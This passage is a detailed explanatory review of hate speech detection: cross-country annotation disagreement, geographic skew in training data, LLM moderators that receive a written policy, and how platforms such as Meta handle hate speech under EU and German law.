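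Most of this disagreement comes from differences between individuals, not nationalities. When Lee and colleagues ignored nationality and formed random groups of five from the same annotations, two groups disagreed on about 19% of posts on average, compared with about 21% for two national groups. That gap is too large to be chance, and Singapore and South Africa disagreed on 26% of posts. Some of Singapore's distance from the others may come from recruitment, since its annotators came from a different online platform.

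Countries disagreed more about local material, agreeing on 76.2% of the 600 newly collected posts compared with 80.5% of the SBIC posts. Two of the researchers examined 400 disputed posts and found that sarcasm was the most common reason for disagreement, followed by personal views on divisive topics.

Lee and colleagues also had a late-2023 version of GPT-4 label the posts. It matched the American labels 80.6% of the time and the Singaporean labels 74.7% of the time. When they asked it whether a post was hateful "in Singapore", its agreement with the Singaporean labels fell slightly, to 73.3%.

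### Where the training posts come from

English datasets consist mostly of posts from the United States and the United Kingdom. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *From Languages to Geographies*, surveyed 75 hate speech datasets in eight languages and used profile locations and geotags to find out where the people who wrote the tweets lived. Arabic tweets came mainly from Jordan, and Spanish tweets from Chile and Spain.

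| Language | Tweets with a known country | Share of all posts in the language's datasets | Over-represented countries | Under-represented countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50,116 | 8% | United States, United Kingdom, Australia, Canada | India, Nigeria, Pakistan |
| Arabic | 247,408 | 52% | Jordan; to a lesser extent Saudi Arabia, Kuwait | Egypt, Algeria, Iraq |
| Spanish | 13,273 | 27% | Chile, Spain | Colombia, Venezuela, Peru |

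The English figures are the least certain because they cover so few of the posts, and people in some countries may be more willing to share their location. A single project can also supply most of the labelled posts in a language. In Arabic, one dataset of tweets from Jordanian cities supplies 403,688 of the 478,326 posts, or 84%.

Researchers who wanted to study Jordan chose its share deliberately. Researchers who build English datasets almost never mention a country. No English dataset in the survey has a stated origin for both its posts and its annotators. About two thirds of the Spanish and Arabic datasets do, and in those the two origins match at least partly. Someone who downloads an English dataset for use in Nigeria may therefore not realise that it reflects American usage.

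A detector trained on posts from one country can miss hate speech in another and flag harmless posts there. The Fulani, an ethnic group, are a frequent target of online hate in Nigeria but not in the United States or the United Kingdom, so training data from those two countries may contain few attacks on them. A detector trained on that data may also flag "Paki" in posts from Pakistan, where it is a neutral abbreviation for a Pakistani, because the word is a racial slur in the United Kingdom.

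### A representative day on Twitter

*HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied one guideline to tweets from many places. From nearly all the tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022, about 375 million, the researchers drew 20,000 at random for each of eight languages and four mainly English-speaking Twitter populations: the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya. Three trained annotators labelled each of the 240,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral. All three agreed on 93.4% of them, but most of the tweets were plainly harmless and so easy to agree on.

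On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful. Offensive tweets were between 2.5 and 19 times as common, depending on the language or country.

The team tested public classifiers, Perspective's identity attack score and two small language models. Their average precision, which summarises a detector's precision across all thresholds, had a mean of 87.2% on HateCheck's test sentences, 40% on existing research datasets and 9.4% on the representative tweets.

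Part of that drop occurs because hateful posts are rarer on Twitter than in the dataset. Suppose a detector catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 2% of the others. In a dataset where 30% of posts are hateful, its precision is about 94%. On Twitter, where 0.7% are hateful, its precision is 22%, even if it handles each kind of post as well as before. The lower figure is still the one that matters to moderators, because they work with posts as they arrive.

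The detectors also had trouble telling hateful tweets from offensive ones. On average, 32.3% of the 50 tweets that the best detector scored highest in each sample were offensive but not hateful. Other false alarms were tweets that quoted hate speech to report or question it.

Many of the hateful tweets that detectors missed attacked people for their politics. Tonneau and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of such examples in training data, but differing definitions probably contribute too. The HateDay guideline counts "Greens are vermin" as hate speech, while most of the laws and platform policies discussed above do not list political affiliation. A classifier trained on one of those narrower definitions would be correct, under that definition, not to flag such a tweet.

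The results for the four countries show how differently one detector can perform in the same language:

| Country | Hateful tweets | Perspective's average precision | Best public classifier trained for hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.5% | 12.3% | 9.8% |
| India | 1.7% | 42.9% | 7.8% |
| Nigeria | 0.3% | 8.6% | 30.9% |
| Kenya | 0.2% | 9.1% | None available |

Perspective, an American tool, had a much higher average precision in India than in the United States. One reason is that hate speech was more common in the Indian sample. Scoring tweets at random would give an average precision of about 1.7% in India and 0.5% in the United States, and Perspective reached about 25 times that in both countries. Another likely reason is that Indian hate speech was often religious, a type that research datasets cover well, while much American hate speech was political.

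Nigeria provides better evidence for local training because both classifiers were tested on the same tweets. The one built for Nigeria had more than three times Perspective's average precision. However, the HateDay guideline was partly based on the definition used for the Nigerian classifier, so some of that classifier's advantage may come from the shared definition and not from local vocabulary. The sample also contained only about 60 hateful tweets.

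A detector trained on American posts is likely to have trouble in another English-speaking country mainly with unfamiliar targets and words. CREHate suggests that national differences over what counts as hateful are real but fairly small, at least among the five countries it covers. The Nigerian comparison suggests that local knowledge can matter much more, but it covers only one country and 60 tweets, which is too little to establish how much more.

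### What the remedies cost

In *From Languages to Geographies*, Tonneau and colleagues recommend that researchers collect posts from the country where they plan to use a classifier and hire annotators from the same place. This is the most direct remedy, but hate speech is so rare that random samples are expensive to annotate. In the Nigerian part of HateDay, three people each read 20,000 tweets to find about 60 hateful ones, or roughly 1,000 judgements for every hateful tweet. Keyword searches are cheaper, but they produce the same kind of narrow samples that caused many of these problems. *Tackling the challenge of generalisable hate speech detection*, Queen Mary University of London's summary of a research review, describes most datasets as still too small to represent the full range of online hate speech.

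Recording several labels for each post can make a dataset useful under more than one definition. HateDay's annotators, for example, noted which group each hateful tweet attacked. CREHate keeps a separate label for each country, but this required 25 judgements per post instead of five. The classifier also has to predict the additional labels. Bäumler and colleagues explain that the simplest method is to train a yes-or-no model for each label, but this takes more computing power and ignores connections between labels.

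The remedy that takes the least work is to set a separate threshold for each country. A platform can label a modest sample of local posts and use it to choose the score at which it acts there. This corrects for a detector that generally scores local posts too high or too low. The platform could also set a threshold for each dialect, but it would then have to guess each user's dialect, which comes close to guessing their race.

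No threshold can separate hateful posts from rude ones when a detector scores the rude ones higher. In all 12 HateDay samples, the best detector had no threshold at which precision and recall were both above 50%. Human review can remove the false alarms, but moderators would have to read at least 10% of all tweets to catch more than 80% of the hateful ones. For English, that meant at least 5.1 million tweets a day. If they read only 1%, they would find 20% to 40% of the hate speech in most of the languages and countries. Platforms may do better with private models, user reports and account histories, none of which the researchers could test.

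## Models that are given the definition with each post

A platform that uses a policy-reading model can change its definition of hate speech by editing the prompt, instead of relabelling thousands of posts and retraining the model. But the model has already seen the term "hate speech" many times in training, and it may apply what it learned there instead of the definition in the prompt.

### How the definition reaches the model

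*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the input as three texts joined together:

q = instruction + policy + content

The model estimates P(violation | q), the probability, given q, that the content violates the policy. The platform acts when this probability exceeds a threshold, as it would with an ordinary classifier.

Suppose the local newspaper puts its five-question guideline in the prompt. The model should label Post A ("Refugees are filth.") hate speech. If the newspaper then deletes refugee and immigration status from the first question, the model should stop flagging it. But the model may continue to flag the post because it looks like hate speech under most definitions in its training data.

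### Models trained to follow a policy

General-purpose language models can apply a definition supplied with each post without special training, but several companies have trained models to do it. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model from the company Zentropi that outputs a single 0 or 1. It was trained on contradictory examples, in which the same post is paired with different policies and so has different labels. One policy might ban subtle slights against many groups, and another only violent threats against a few. A model that had only learned what hate speech usually looks like would get many of these examples wrong.

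The method needs policies that leave little room for interpretation. To find ambiguous wording, the team had a language model rephrase each policy without changing its meaning. A moderation tool based on GPT-4 then labelled the same posts under both versions, and people read the posts whose labels differed. The team revised the policy until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 score above 0.9. They then made stricter and looser versions of each finished policy and, in some subject areas, versions that differed in a single detail, such as whether one group was protected.

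CoPE reached an F1 score of 0.91 on hate speech but only 0.73 on harassment. GPT-4o reached 0.87 on hate speech. The posts and policies in this test were new to CoPE, but the policies were variants of those it had trained on. ETHOS, a public dataset with its own definition, better tests how CoPE handles an unfamiliar policy, and the two models tied on it at 0.84. Chakrabarti and colleagues left out rules that depend on an author's intentions or on whether a claim is true, so CoPE's training fits the newspaper's guideline much better than a criminal statute.

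OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes that anyone can download. The larger model's information page, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, advertises it with the phrase "Bring your own policy". Unlike CoPE, these models write out their reasoning before giving a label. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes an internal test in which each model received several policies at once and passed only if it labelled a text correctly under all of them.

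| Model | Texts with every label correct |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI uses internally | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the policy training | 32.5% |

These figures understate how often the models judge a single policy correctly, because one wrong label makes the whole answer count as wrong. If each text came with five policies and a model judged each correctly 86% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all five right for only about 47% of the texts (0.86⁵). OpenAI does not give the actual number of policies. The gap of almost 14 points between gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the model it was built from is more informative, because it suggests that training a model to follow policies helps. The test covers OpenAI's moderation policies in general, with no separate result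 for hate speech.

OpenAI warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and that gpt-oss-safeguard's written reasoning may misstate the policy. So a moderator can't treat a convincing explanation as proof that the model applied the rule.

Speed is another limit. Majumdar and colleagues found that Gemma 4, an open model from Google, handled about 49 posts with images per minute with Bluesky's full policy in the prompt. At that rate, keeping up with the 375 million tweets posted on the day HateDay sampled would take more than 5,000 copies of the model. OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to select which content goes to its Safety Reasoner, but this brings back a fixed definition at the first stage. If a platform adds a group to its policy and the fast classifier hasn't learned to flag attacks on that group, those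 posts won't reach the policy-reading model.

Training for moderation can make a model worse at following someone else's policy. Majumdar and colleagues gave several models Bluesky's rules and the 1,000 random posts, 2.7% of which people had judged unsafe. The models included Llama Guard 4, Meta's moderation tool with fixed categories, and Shieldstral, a 2026 moderation model from Mistral that is meant to accept any policy. The table compares each of these two with the general-purpose model from the same company.

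| Model | Policy in the prompt | Posts flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Its own categories | 11.5% | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Bluesky's | 7.5% | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Llama 4 | Bluesky's | 6.7% | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Shieldstral | Bluesky's | 34.2% | 0.07 | 0.96 |
| Mistral | Bluesky's | 9.7% | 0.22 | 0.88 |

Giving Llama Guard Bluesky's policy improved its results, but Llama 4 still found more violations with fewer false alarms. Shieldstral flagged a third of all posts. A buyer should test a "policy-adaptive" model against an ordinary one before paying for it.

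### What platforms have disclosed

In March 2026, Meta announced that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI systems for content enforcement and rely less on outside moderation companies (Meta, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the new tools are built on large language models. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while Meta's previous coverage was about 80 languages. In early tests, they caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes deployment as just beginning.

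Neither of Meta's March announcements gives results for hate speech or explains whether the models receive the policy text with each post. A language model can also learn a policy through training, but then it has the same main drawback as older classifiers.

Less is publicly known about other platforms. TechInformed reports that the chat platform Discord gave OpenAI early feedback on gpt-oss-safeguard, but this does not mean that Discord uses the model for moderation.

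### Small models with and without a definition

Melis and colleagues tested how much a definition changes the answers of three small open models (Llama-3, Mistral and Flan-T5). They assembled 17 definitions for each test from their building blocks, using uniform wording so that definitions differed only in the blocks they contained. The basic version covers content with malevolent intentions towards a group or individual because of characteristics attributed to the group. Longer versions add, for example, a list of characteristics, an exception for attacks on someone's personality or opinions, or a clause on implicit hate.

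Each model labelled 3,901 texts from each of three datasets, with no definition, with the dataset's own definition and with the assembled ones. The datasets are HateCheck (artificial test sentences), Learning from the Worst (deliberately difficult examples) and Measuring Hate Speech (real social media posts). The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless texts, on a scale of 0 to 100.

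| Dataset | Model | No definition | Dataset's own definition | Best of 17 assembled definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | Llama-3 | 84.8 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| | Mistral | 78.6 | 75.1 | 81.7 |
| | Flan-T5 | 72.2 | 76.0 | 76.3 |
| Learning from the Worst | Llama-3 | 72.1 | 73.9 | 74.2 |
| | Mistral | 56.1 | 53.8 | 62.2 |
| | Flan-T5 | 61.0 | 62.4 | 64.2 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Llama-3 | 75.9 | 74.2 | 74.7 |
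| | Mistral | 79.1 | 77.1 | 78.2 |
| | Flan-T5 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 75.5 |

Giving the model a dataset's own definition beat giving it no definition in only four of the nine cases, even though the dataset's labels are supposed to follow that definition. The last column makes the assembled definitions look better than they are, because it shows the best of 17 attempts on the same texts. Even so, they did worse than no definition in three cases.

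Llama-3's 84.8 on HateCheck is the highest score in the table, but Melis and colleagues suspect that its training data included the test sentences. If so, the score is a poor guide to how it would judge new posts. They also found that Llama-3 tended to flag too many harmless texts, especially when the prompt contained a definition. Mistral instead missed too many hateful texts.

HateCheck, which Paul Röttger and others published in 2021, can show where a model goes wrong as well as how often. Each of its 29 small tests is made of sentences that pose one difficulty, such as a hateful word disguised by unusual spelling, a negated hateful statement, or hate speech quoted to condemn it. All three models had the most trouble with the last kind, known as counter-speech. Llama-3 mislabelled 93.75% of these sentences, such as one that calls anyone who says they hate gay people a bigot. A platform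 that relied on Llama-3 would remove posts that object to abuse.

Adding a clause to the definition could reduce the errors it was meant to prevent but cause others. When the definition included exceptions for merely offensive content, Mistral's error rate on misleading but harmless sentences fell from 34.8% to 23.3%. Its error rate on hateful sentences with disguised spelling rose from 20.8% to 29.2%, although the exceptions did not cover those sentences. The exceptions seem to have made the model more lenient in general. This is a serious fault in a model meant to follow a written policy, because a moderator who adds an exception for satire does not expect the model to miss misspelled slurs.

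These models are small and several years old. Their results match those of Korre and colleagues, whose Llama 3 model scored almost as well under Syria's race-only definition as under broader ones. However, neither study shows how larger models behave.

### Longer policies and newer models

In September 2026 Majumdar and colleagues tested GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.5 and several open models with prompts that included different amounts of Bluesky's policy. The shortest prompt gave only the names and descriptions of Bluesky's labels. Longer prompts added the reasons behind the policy, detailed rules with exceptions, or both. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators use, so the detailed rules came from the company that supplies its automated labels.

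When given only the label descriptions, the models flagged far more posts than the human annotators did. Detailed rules roughly halved the flagging rates and raised F1 scores by up to 25%. The models apparently applied a broader idea of harmful content when the prompt allowed it, much as Röttger and colleagues' annotators relied on their own opinions when given only a short definition.

With the full policy, Gemini 3.5 found 67% of the violations in the random posts (recall), and 55% of its flags were correct (precision). GPT-5.6 found 58% of the violations, and 31% of its flags were correct. Both found far more violations than Bluesky's own moderation service. These figures are only a rough guide to hate speech because they are based on fewer than 30 violations and cover sexual and violent images as well as intolerance.

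Two models can also apply the same policy differently. One post crudely insulted both Christ and the reader. Gemma 4 labelled it intolerance for attacking Christian beliefs, while the Chinese model Qwen 3.5 labelled it rude. When two members of the team reviewed the cases on which these models disagreed, they had low agreement about which model was right (kappa of 0.27), so some of the disagreement comes from the policy itself. When asked to cite the rules that supported their labels, the two models together left about 40% of the policy's 177 rules uncited.

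A platform can also show a model earlier decisions instead of rules. Majumdar and colleagues gave the models ten typical examples for each label, and Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 score of 0.59, almost the same as with the full policy (0.60). But the examples made Gemini 3.5 almost three times as expensive to run and GPT-5.6 32 times as expensive. The system in *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the examples out of the prompt. It searches a library of labelled posts for the ones most similar to a new post and classifies the new post by a vote over their labels. This could suit a rule that is easier to illustrate than to write down, but to change the policy, a platform has to find and relabel every affected post in the library.

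### Legal definitions in the prompt

A statute is harder for models to apply than a platform policy because it contains elements that are not part of the ordinary meaning of "hate speech". In *Conditioning Large Language Models on Legal Systems?* (2025), Ludwig, Zesch and Zufall gave models different amounts of knowledge about § 130 of the German Criminal Code, which covers incitement to hatred. According to *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*, the prompts ranged from the title of the offence, through its full or simplified text, to a breakdown into separate questions. The models did better with more abstract prompts than with concrete ones. They barely matched laypeople who used the annotation scheme, and legal experts did much better.

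The test used 150 posts from the dataset that Zufall and colleagues had labelled under the EU Framework Decision, which covers fewer groups than § 130. A model that correctly applied the text of § 130 to an attack on refugees could therefore be marked wrong. This might explain part of the surprising result, although the models may simply have handled long legal text poorly.

In the 2026 GermEval competition on insult and defamation, concrete legal knowledge was more useful. The organisers' data included 3,263 labelled German tweets, about 13% of them criminally relevant under §§ 185 to 187. The labels follow six yes-or-no decisions, such as whether the post targets a living person or a specific group, whether it is disparaging, and whether it states a fact or an opinion. If it states a fact, the assessment stops, because a court would need evidence of whether it was true.

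A team from Munich tried four kinds of prompt on four open models. The table gives the average macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 1.

| Legal knowledge in the prompt | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Section numbers and titles | 0.534 |
| Description of the offences | 0.567 |
| All six decisions in one prompt | 0.559 |
| Six separate prompts, one per decision | 0.592 |

The choice of model affected the results more than the choice of prompt. The best of the four models, Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters, scored 0.733 when one prompt covered all six decisions and included eight similar tweets as examples. It found 74% of the criminally relevant tweets, but more than half of its flags were wrong.

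GPT-5.5, by far the largest model in the study, scored 0.440 when the prompt gave only the section titles, which is lower than the roughly 0.47 that a system flagging no tweets would have scored. With six separate prompts and labelled examples, it scored 0.716. The improvement shows that a strong model's background knowledge of German law was not enough without guidance on how to apply it. The team changed the instructions and the examples together, so the result does not show which helped more.

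The team also trained a much smaller Gemma model on the labelled tweets, and it scored 0.741. Its flags were right 70% of the time, but it missed 57% of the criminally relevant tweets. A reporting centre that wants to find as many offences as possible would therefore do better with the prompted model, if people check its flags. The Munich team recommends the prompted models only for sorting posts before human review.

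### A statute as a fixed logical tree

Splitting an offence into questions still leaves open how to combine the answers. In Rulemapping, a lawyer fixes the combination in advance as a logical tree, and a language model answers only the individual questions. von Cossel tested this on § 130(1) no. 1. In the following formula, ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or":

offence = (H ∨ V) ∧ P ∧ (G ∨ S ∨ I)

- H: the post incites hatred.
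- V: the post calls for violent or arbitrary measures.
- P: the post is suited to disturbing the public peace.
- G: the target is a national, racial, religious or ethnic group.
- S: the target is a section of the population.
- I: the target is an individual, attacked for belonging to such a group or section.

Take the post that says German "potatoes" deserve to be wiped out. V is true because the post calls for violence, so the first bracket is true whatever the answer to H. G is true because Germans are a national group. S is true as well, because Germans make up only about 90% of the country's residents and are therefore a section of the population. On von Cossel's reading P is false, because Germans are the majority. The formula becomes:

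true ∧ false ∧ true = false

The charge fails because one element is not met, even though the post is violent and targets a protected group. The tree also shows a reviewer exactly where to object. For example, a lawyer who thinks that abuse of a majority can disturb the public peace only has to challenge P.

For the experiment, a legal researcher who did not specialise in § 130 spent about three hours building a slightly more detailed tree and writing a short legal explanation for each question. Refining it on about 50 other posts took another four to five hours. The language model answered each question with yes or no, and a program combined the answers.

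Von Cossel compared the tree with two ordinary prompts. The plain prompt only told the model to decide whether a post was punishable under § 130(1). The long prompt contained the statute, definitions of each element and a description of how they fit together, and it told the model to work through them in order. The model could still reach a conclusion that contradicted its intermediate answers. The table gives precision and recall on 868 posts from the legal dataset that both lay annotators had labeled the same way.

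| Model | Plain prompt | Long legal prompt | Fixed tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.35 / 0.89 | 0.49 / 0.69 | 0.86 / 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.37 / 0.91 | 0.34 / 0.99 | 0.83 / 0.84 |
| o1 | 0.34 / 1.00 | 0.36 / 1.00 | 0.80 / 0.82 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.28 / 1.00 | 0.37 / 0.93 | 0.48 / 0.91 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.34 / 0.95 | 0.37 / 0.94 | 0.75 / 0.50 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.33 / 0.97 | 0.29 / 1.00 | 0.73 / 0.14 |

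With the plain prompt, about two thirds of Mistral Large's flags were wrong. The long prompt reduced that to about half but made the model miss more illegal posts. With the tree, 14% of its flags were wrong, and it missed no more illegal posts than with the plain prompt. The study's abstract gives a precision of 0.80 to 0.86 for Rulemapping "across diverse LLMs", but only three of the six models reached that range.

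The other three models show the weakness of a strict tree. If a model recognises each of three required parts 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will recognise all three only 73% of the time (0.9³). A model that answers yes too rarely does much worse, and GPT-5 mini missed 86% of the punishable posts. DeepSeek V3 answered yes too often, and more than half of its flags were wrong even with the strict tree.

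Most of the models with ordinary prompts also flagged posts about Holocaust denial, sometimes when a post only mentioned it. Denial is a crime under § 130(3), but the prompt covered only § 130(1). Von Cossel calls this scope drift, where a model applies a general notion of what is offensive or illegal instead of the rule it was given. These flags are clear failures in a test of whether models follow a definition, though some would be useful to a platform that wants to find anything illegal in Germany.

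The reported size of the improvement may not be reliable. Leaving out the 132 posts on which the annotators disagreed made the test easier. The published scores also imply roughly 80 punishable posts among the remaining 868, about twice as many as were originally reported for all 1,000, so the two studies apparently derived the label differently. Finally, the "potatoes" post is punishable under the original annotation scheme, so the tree's answer would count as a mistake even if it were correct under § 130(1).

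The results were weaker on the 102 posts that a legal expert had labelled. GPT-4o with the tree found eight of the nine punishable posts and wrongly flagged five others, a precision of 0.62. With the long prompt, it found all nine but wrongly flagged 22 others. Mistral Large's precision with the tree fell to 0.53. Nine posts are too few to measure recall, because eight of nine is compatible with a true recall of about 57% to 98%.

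Von Cossel works for the Rulemapping Group as well as a Max Planck Institute, and the experiments used the company's commercial software. The results for each post are public, so others can check the scores, but an independent test would be more convincing. The six models are also no longer among the strongest, and a newer one might follow the long prompt well enough to make the tree unnecessary. However, GPT-5.5's results on defamation suggest that strong models still benefit from separate questions.

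### A checklist with learned weights

Girón and colleagues also split the task into questions, but their system, xList-Hate, learns from labelled posts how to combine the answers. A language model answers ten yes-or-no questions about each post, without seeing its other answers and without ever having to decide whether the post is hate speech. The questions cover:

1. a protected target
2. derogatory or hostile content
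3. slurs
4. dehumanisation
5. scapegoating
6. calls for discrimination or exclusion
7. threats or wishes of harm
8. incitement to violence
9. whether the writer endorses the message or only quotes or mocks it
10. whether members of the group would probably feel harmed.

The ten yes-or-no answers can form 1,024 combinations. A small decision tree, trained on an existing dataset, turns each combination into a label. Post C, the calm proposal to bar members of a religion from public office, should get a yes for a protected target and for exclusion, but a no for slurs and violence. Whether the tree labels that combination as hate speech depends on how the dataset's annotators labeled similar posts.

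The checklist did better than a direct question in nearly every test with models of at least three billion parameters. On HateXplain, it raised the AUC of Gemma 3 27B from 0.605 to 0.802, where 0.5 is chance level. But the direct question came with no definition or examples, whereas the checklist questions came with explanations, examples and a trained tree. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether ten questions work better than one good definition.

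Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, using the checklist and a decision tree trained on HateXplain, had an average AUC of 0.90 on four other datasets, compared with 0.66 for the ordinary classifier. When the training data came from the broader Measuring Hate Speech dataset, the classifier was slightly better (0.91 against 0.90). The checklist therefore seems most useful when labelled data is narrow.

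Rulemapping suits a platform that has to apply a particular statute, because a lawyer sets the tree and training data can't change it. xList-Hate is easier to adapt to a community's existing decisions, but the labels it is trained on again supply part of the definition. If the definition changes, the platform can reuse the ten answers and retrain only the tree, unless the new rule depends on something the questions don't cover. Both methods need several model calls per post. The checklist took 1.2 seconds per post with Mistral's model and 2.7 seconds with Gemma 3 27B on a single graphics processor.

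### Flexible rules and hidden habits

Policy-reading models are most useful to platforms whose rules change often or differ between communities. A small forum can write its own definition without hiring annotators, and users can read the rule that the model receives. With such a model, Meta would have needed to edit a prompt for its January 2025 revision instead of collecting thousands of new labels. But a company can also change its removal criteria overnight, and outsiders cannot check the effect unless it publishes the prompt.

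The main objection is that a model may not apply the definition it is given. A platform might publish a narrow definition in good faith while its model enforces a broader one learned in training. The false alarms under § 130(1) and Llama-3's errors on counter-speech are good evidence for people worried about over-removal. Mistral also missed hateful sentences after Melis and colleagues added an exception, which supports concerns about under-removal. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite research in which small changes in a prompt's wording led to inconsistent decisions.

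A model can score well on one policy without following it if the decisions it would make anyway happen to match the policy. A better test is to change one clause and compare the model's decisions before and after. If the newspaper removes refugees from its guideline, Post A should pass, but the same sentence about Muslims should still be flagged. If both decisions stay the same, the change has had no effect on the model. If both posts pass, the model has become more lenient in general. A platform can run this test on a few hundred posts before each change to its rules. The evidence so far favours detailed rules, a separate question for each element, and human review of the results.

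The Oversight Board opened an inquiry into these systems on 1 October 2026. In Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), it asks for public comments on six subjects:

- how moderation by language models compares with existing classifiers and human reviewers
- how to design such systems, including when to pass a post to a person
- how to let models consider context without bias or invented claims
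- how well they work in languages with little training data, and on images, audio and video
- what to tell users about decisions, and how appeals should work
- how to test and audit the systems.

The Oversight Board plans to publish guidance for all companies, drawing partly on early, confidential access to Meta's new system. It has welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better explanations for users, but warns that language models struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. Its access could help show how the new system performs on hate speech, which Meta's announcements leave open. Because the access is confidential, outsiders will depend on what evidence the Board can publish.

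## Using one detector under many legal systems

Large platforms mostly enforce their own rules worldwide, largely through automated detection, and consider national law when someone reports a post as illegal or an authority orders them to act. A model that takes a written policy as input could instead apply German law to posts shown in Germany and Canadian law to posts shown in Canada, but this would be more complicated.

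### Platform rules first, local law second

Meta's *How we assess reports of content violating local law* describes what happens on Facebook, Instagram and Threads after a government, court or member of the public reports a post as illegal:

1. Meta checks the post against its Community Standards, the global rules that include the Hateful Conduct policy. If the post breaks them, Meta removes it everywhere and the legal question never comes up.
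2. If the post complies with the rules, Meta's lawyers check whether the request is valid and whether the post breaks local law.
3. Meta assesses the request under human rights standards, for example by considering whether a restriction is necessary and proportionate. It also weighs outside risks, such as fines or the arrest of its employees.
4. If Meta decides to act, it hides the post only in the country where the post is allegedly illegal.

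The last step is called geoblocking. Meta notifies the affected user but imposes no other penalty, according to Meta's *Locally Illegal Content, Products, or Services*. Meta removes advertisements worldwide instead of geoblocking them.

Meta's automated systems search for breaches of its Community Standards before anyone complains. By default, they don't search for and block breaches of national law at scale, but a few countries require Meta to do this. In its report for the second half of 2025, Meta attributes comparatively high numbers of restrictions to these automatic blocks.

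Geoblocking also limits the reach of laws that suppress political speech. One of Meta's *Case studies* concerns demands against pages and profiles of activists and overseas organisations that criticised the Vietnamese government. None of the content broke Meta's rules. Meta temporarily hid 23 of them in Vietnam and did not restrict 77 others, so readers abroad could still see them all. Some authorities demand worldwide removal instead, and Meta's *Global restrictions* says the company opposes such demands and appeals where it can.

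### Why the platform's definition usually prevails

Post A ("Refugees are filth.") is probably a crime in Germany, but Meta's rules allow it. A detector that applies those rules correctly won't flag it. If a German user reports it as hate speech, Meta's reviewers will compare it with the Hateful Conduct policy and leave it up. Only a report that it is illegal should lead to a legal review, and even if that report succeeded, Meta would hide the post only in Germany.

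Few users choose that route. Das NETTZ (2025), a German organisation that works against online hate, showed people content it considered legally relevant and randomly assigned them to simulated reporting menus. On Meta's menu, 9% used the channel for illegal content, compared with 2% on TikTok's and 11% on X's. In interviews, users said the channel was hard to find. Many picked the first category that seemed to fit, and some avoided the legal option because they weren't sure the content was illegal.

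The same order of enforcement can also lead platforms to remove lawful speech. Post C, the calm proposal to bar members of a religion from public office, is lawful in the United States and probably in Germany and Canada. It breaks Meta's rule against political exclusion, so Meta would remove it in all three countries without checking local law.

### Notices, reasons and the 2025 code in the EU

The Digital Services Act (DSA) relies on other EU and national laws to define illegal content and does not define hate speech itself. It also bars authorities from requiring platforms to monitor all posts for illegal content. A platform's duty to act on a particular post usually begins with a notice or an order.

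Under Article 16, anyone can notify a platform of a post they consider illegal, but they must explain why and give its exact location. If a careful reviewer could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination, the platform counts as knowing about the post and risks liability unless it acts promptly. This test is easy to apply to a banned Nazi slogan but harder to apply to Post A, whose illegality depends on how German courts interpret an attack on human dignity. Platforms give priority to notices from approved organisations, known as trusted flaggers, but still make the decision themselves. National authorities can also issue orders under Article 9.

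When a platform restricts a post, it must send the user a statement of reasons. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) lists what the statement must contain: the restriction, its territorial scope and duration where relevant, the facts, any use of automation, the legal or contractual ground, and the available means of redress. A German user whose post Meta geoblocks should therefore learn that it is hidden only in Germany and which law Meta relied on.

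In January 2025, the European Commission brought a revised code of conduct on illegal hate speech into the DSA framework. Its signatories, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, commit to reviewing at least two thirds of the notices from designated monitoring organisations within 24 hours. The code is voluntary and sets no quota for removing posts. Under the 2016 code, companies agreed to check notices against their own rules first and against national law "where necessary". Meta still follows that order.

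### Germany before and after NetzDG

Germany used to set stricter deadlines under its Network Enforcement Act of 2017 (NetzDG), which applied to social networks with at least two million registered users in the country. After a complaint, these networks had to remove or block "manifestly unlawful" content within 24 hours and other unlawful content generally within seven days. The act relied on existing speech offences, including § 130 and insult, rather than creating new ones, and allowed fines of up to €50 million for systematic failures.

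NetzDG made platforms examine many more posts under criminal law, but most complaints did not lead to action. In the first half of 2023, Facebook received 124,597 complaints and removed or blocked content in 13.1% of cases. YouTube received 193,131 and did so in 15.98%, according to The Future of Free Speech's *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online* (2024).

Germany repealed almost all of NetzDG in May 2024, when its Digital Services Act (Digitale-Dienste-Gesetz) took effect. That law mainly organises German enforcement of the EU regulation and gives the Federal Network Agency the leading role. § 130 still applies, but platforms no longer have fixed deadlines. They must instead handle notices in a timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner, so the seven-day limit no longer applies to a difficult case like Post A.

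### The United Kingdom's lower standard of proof

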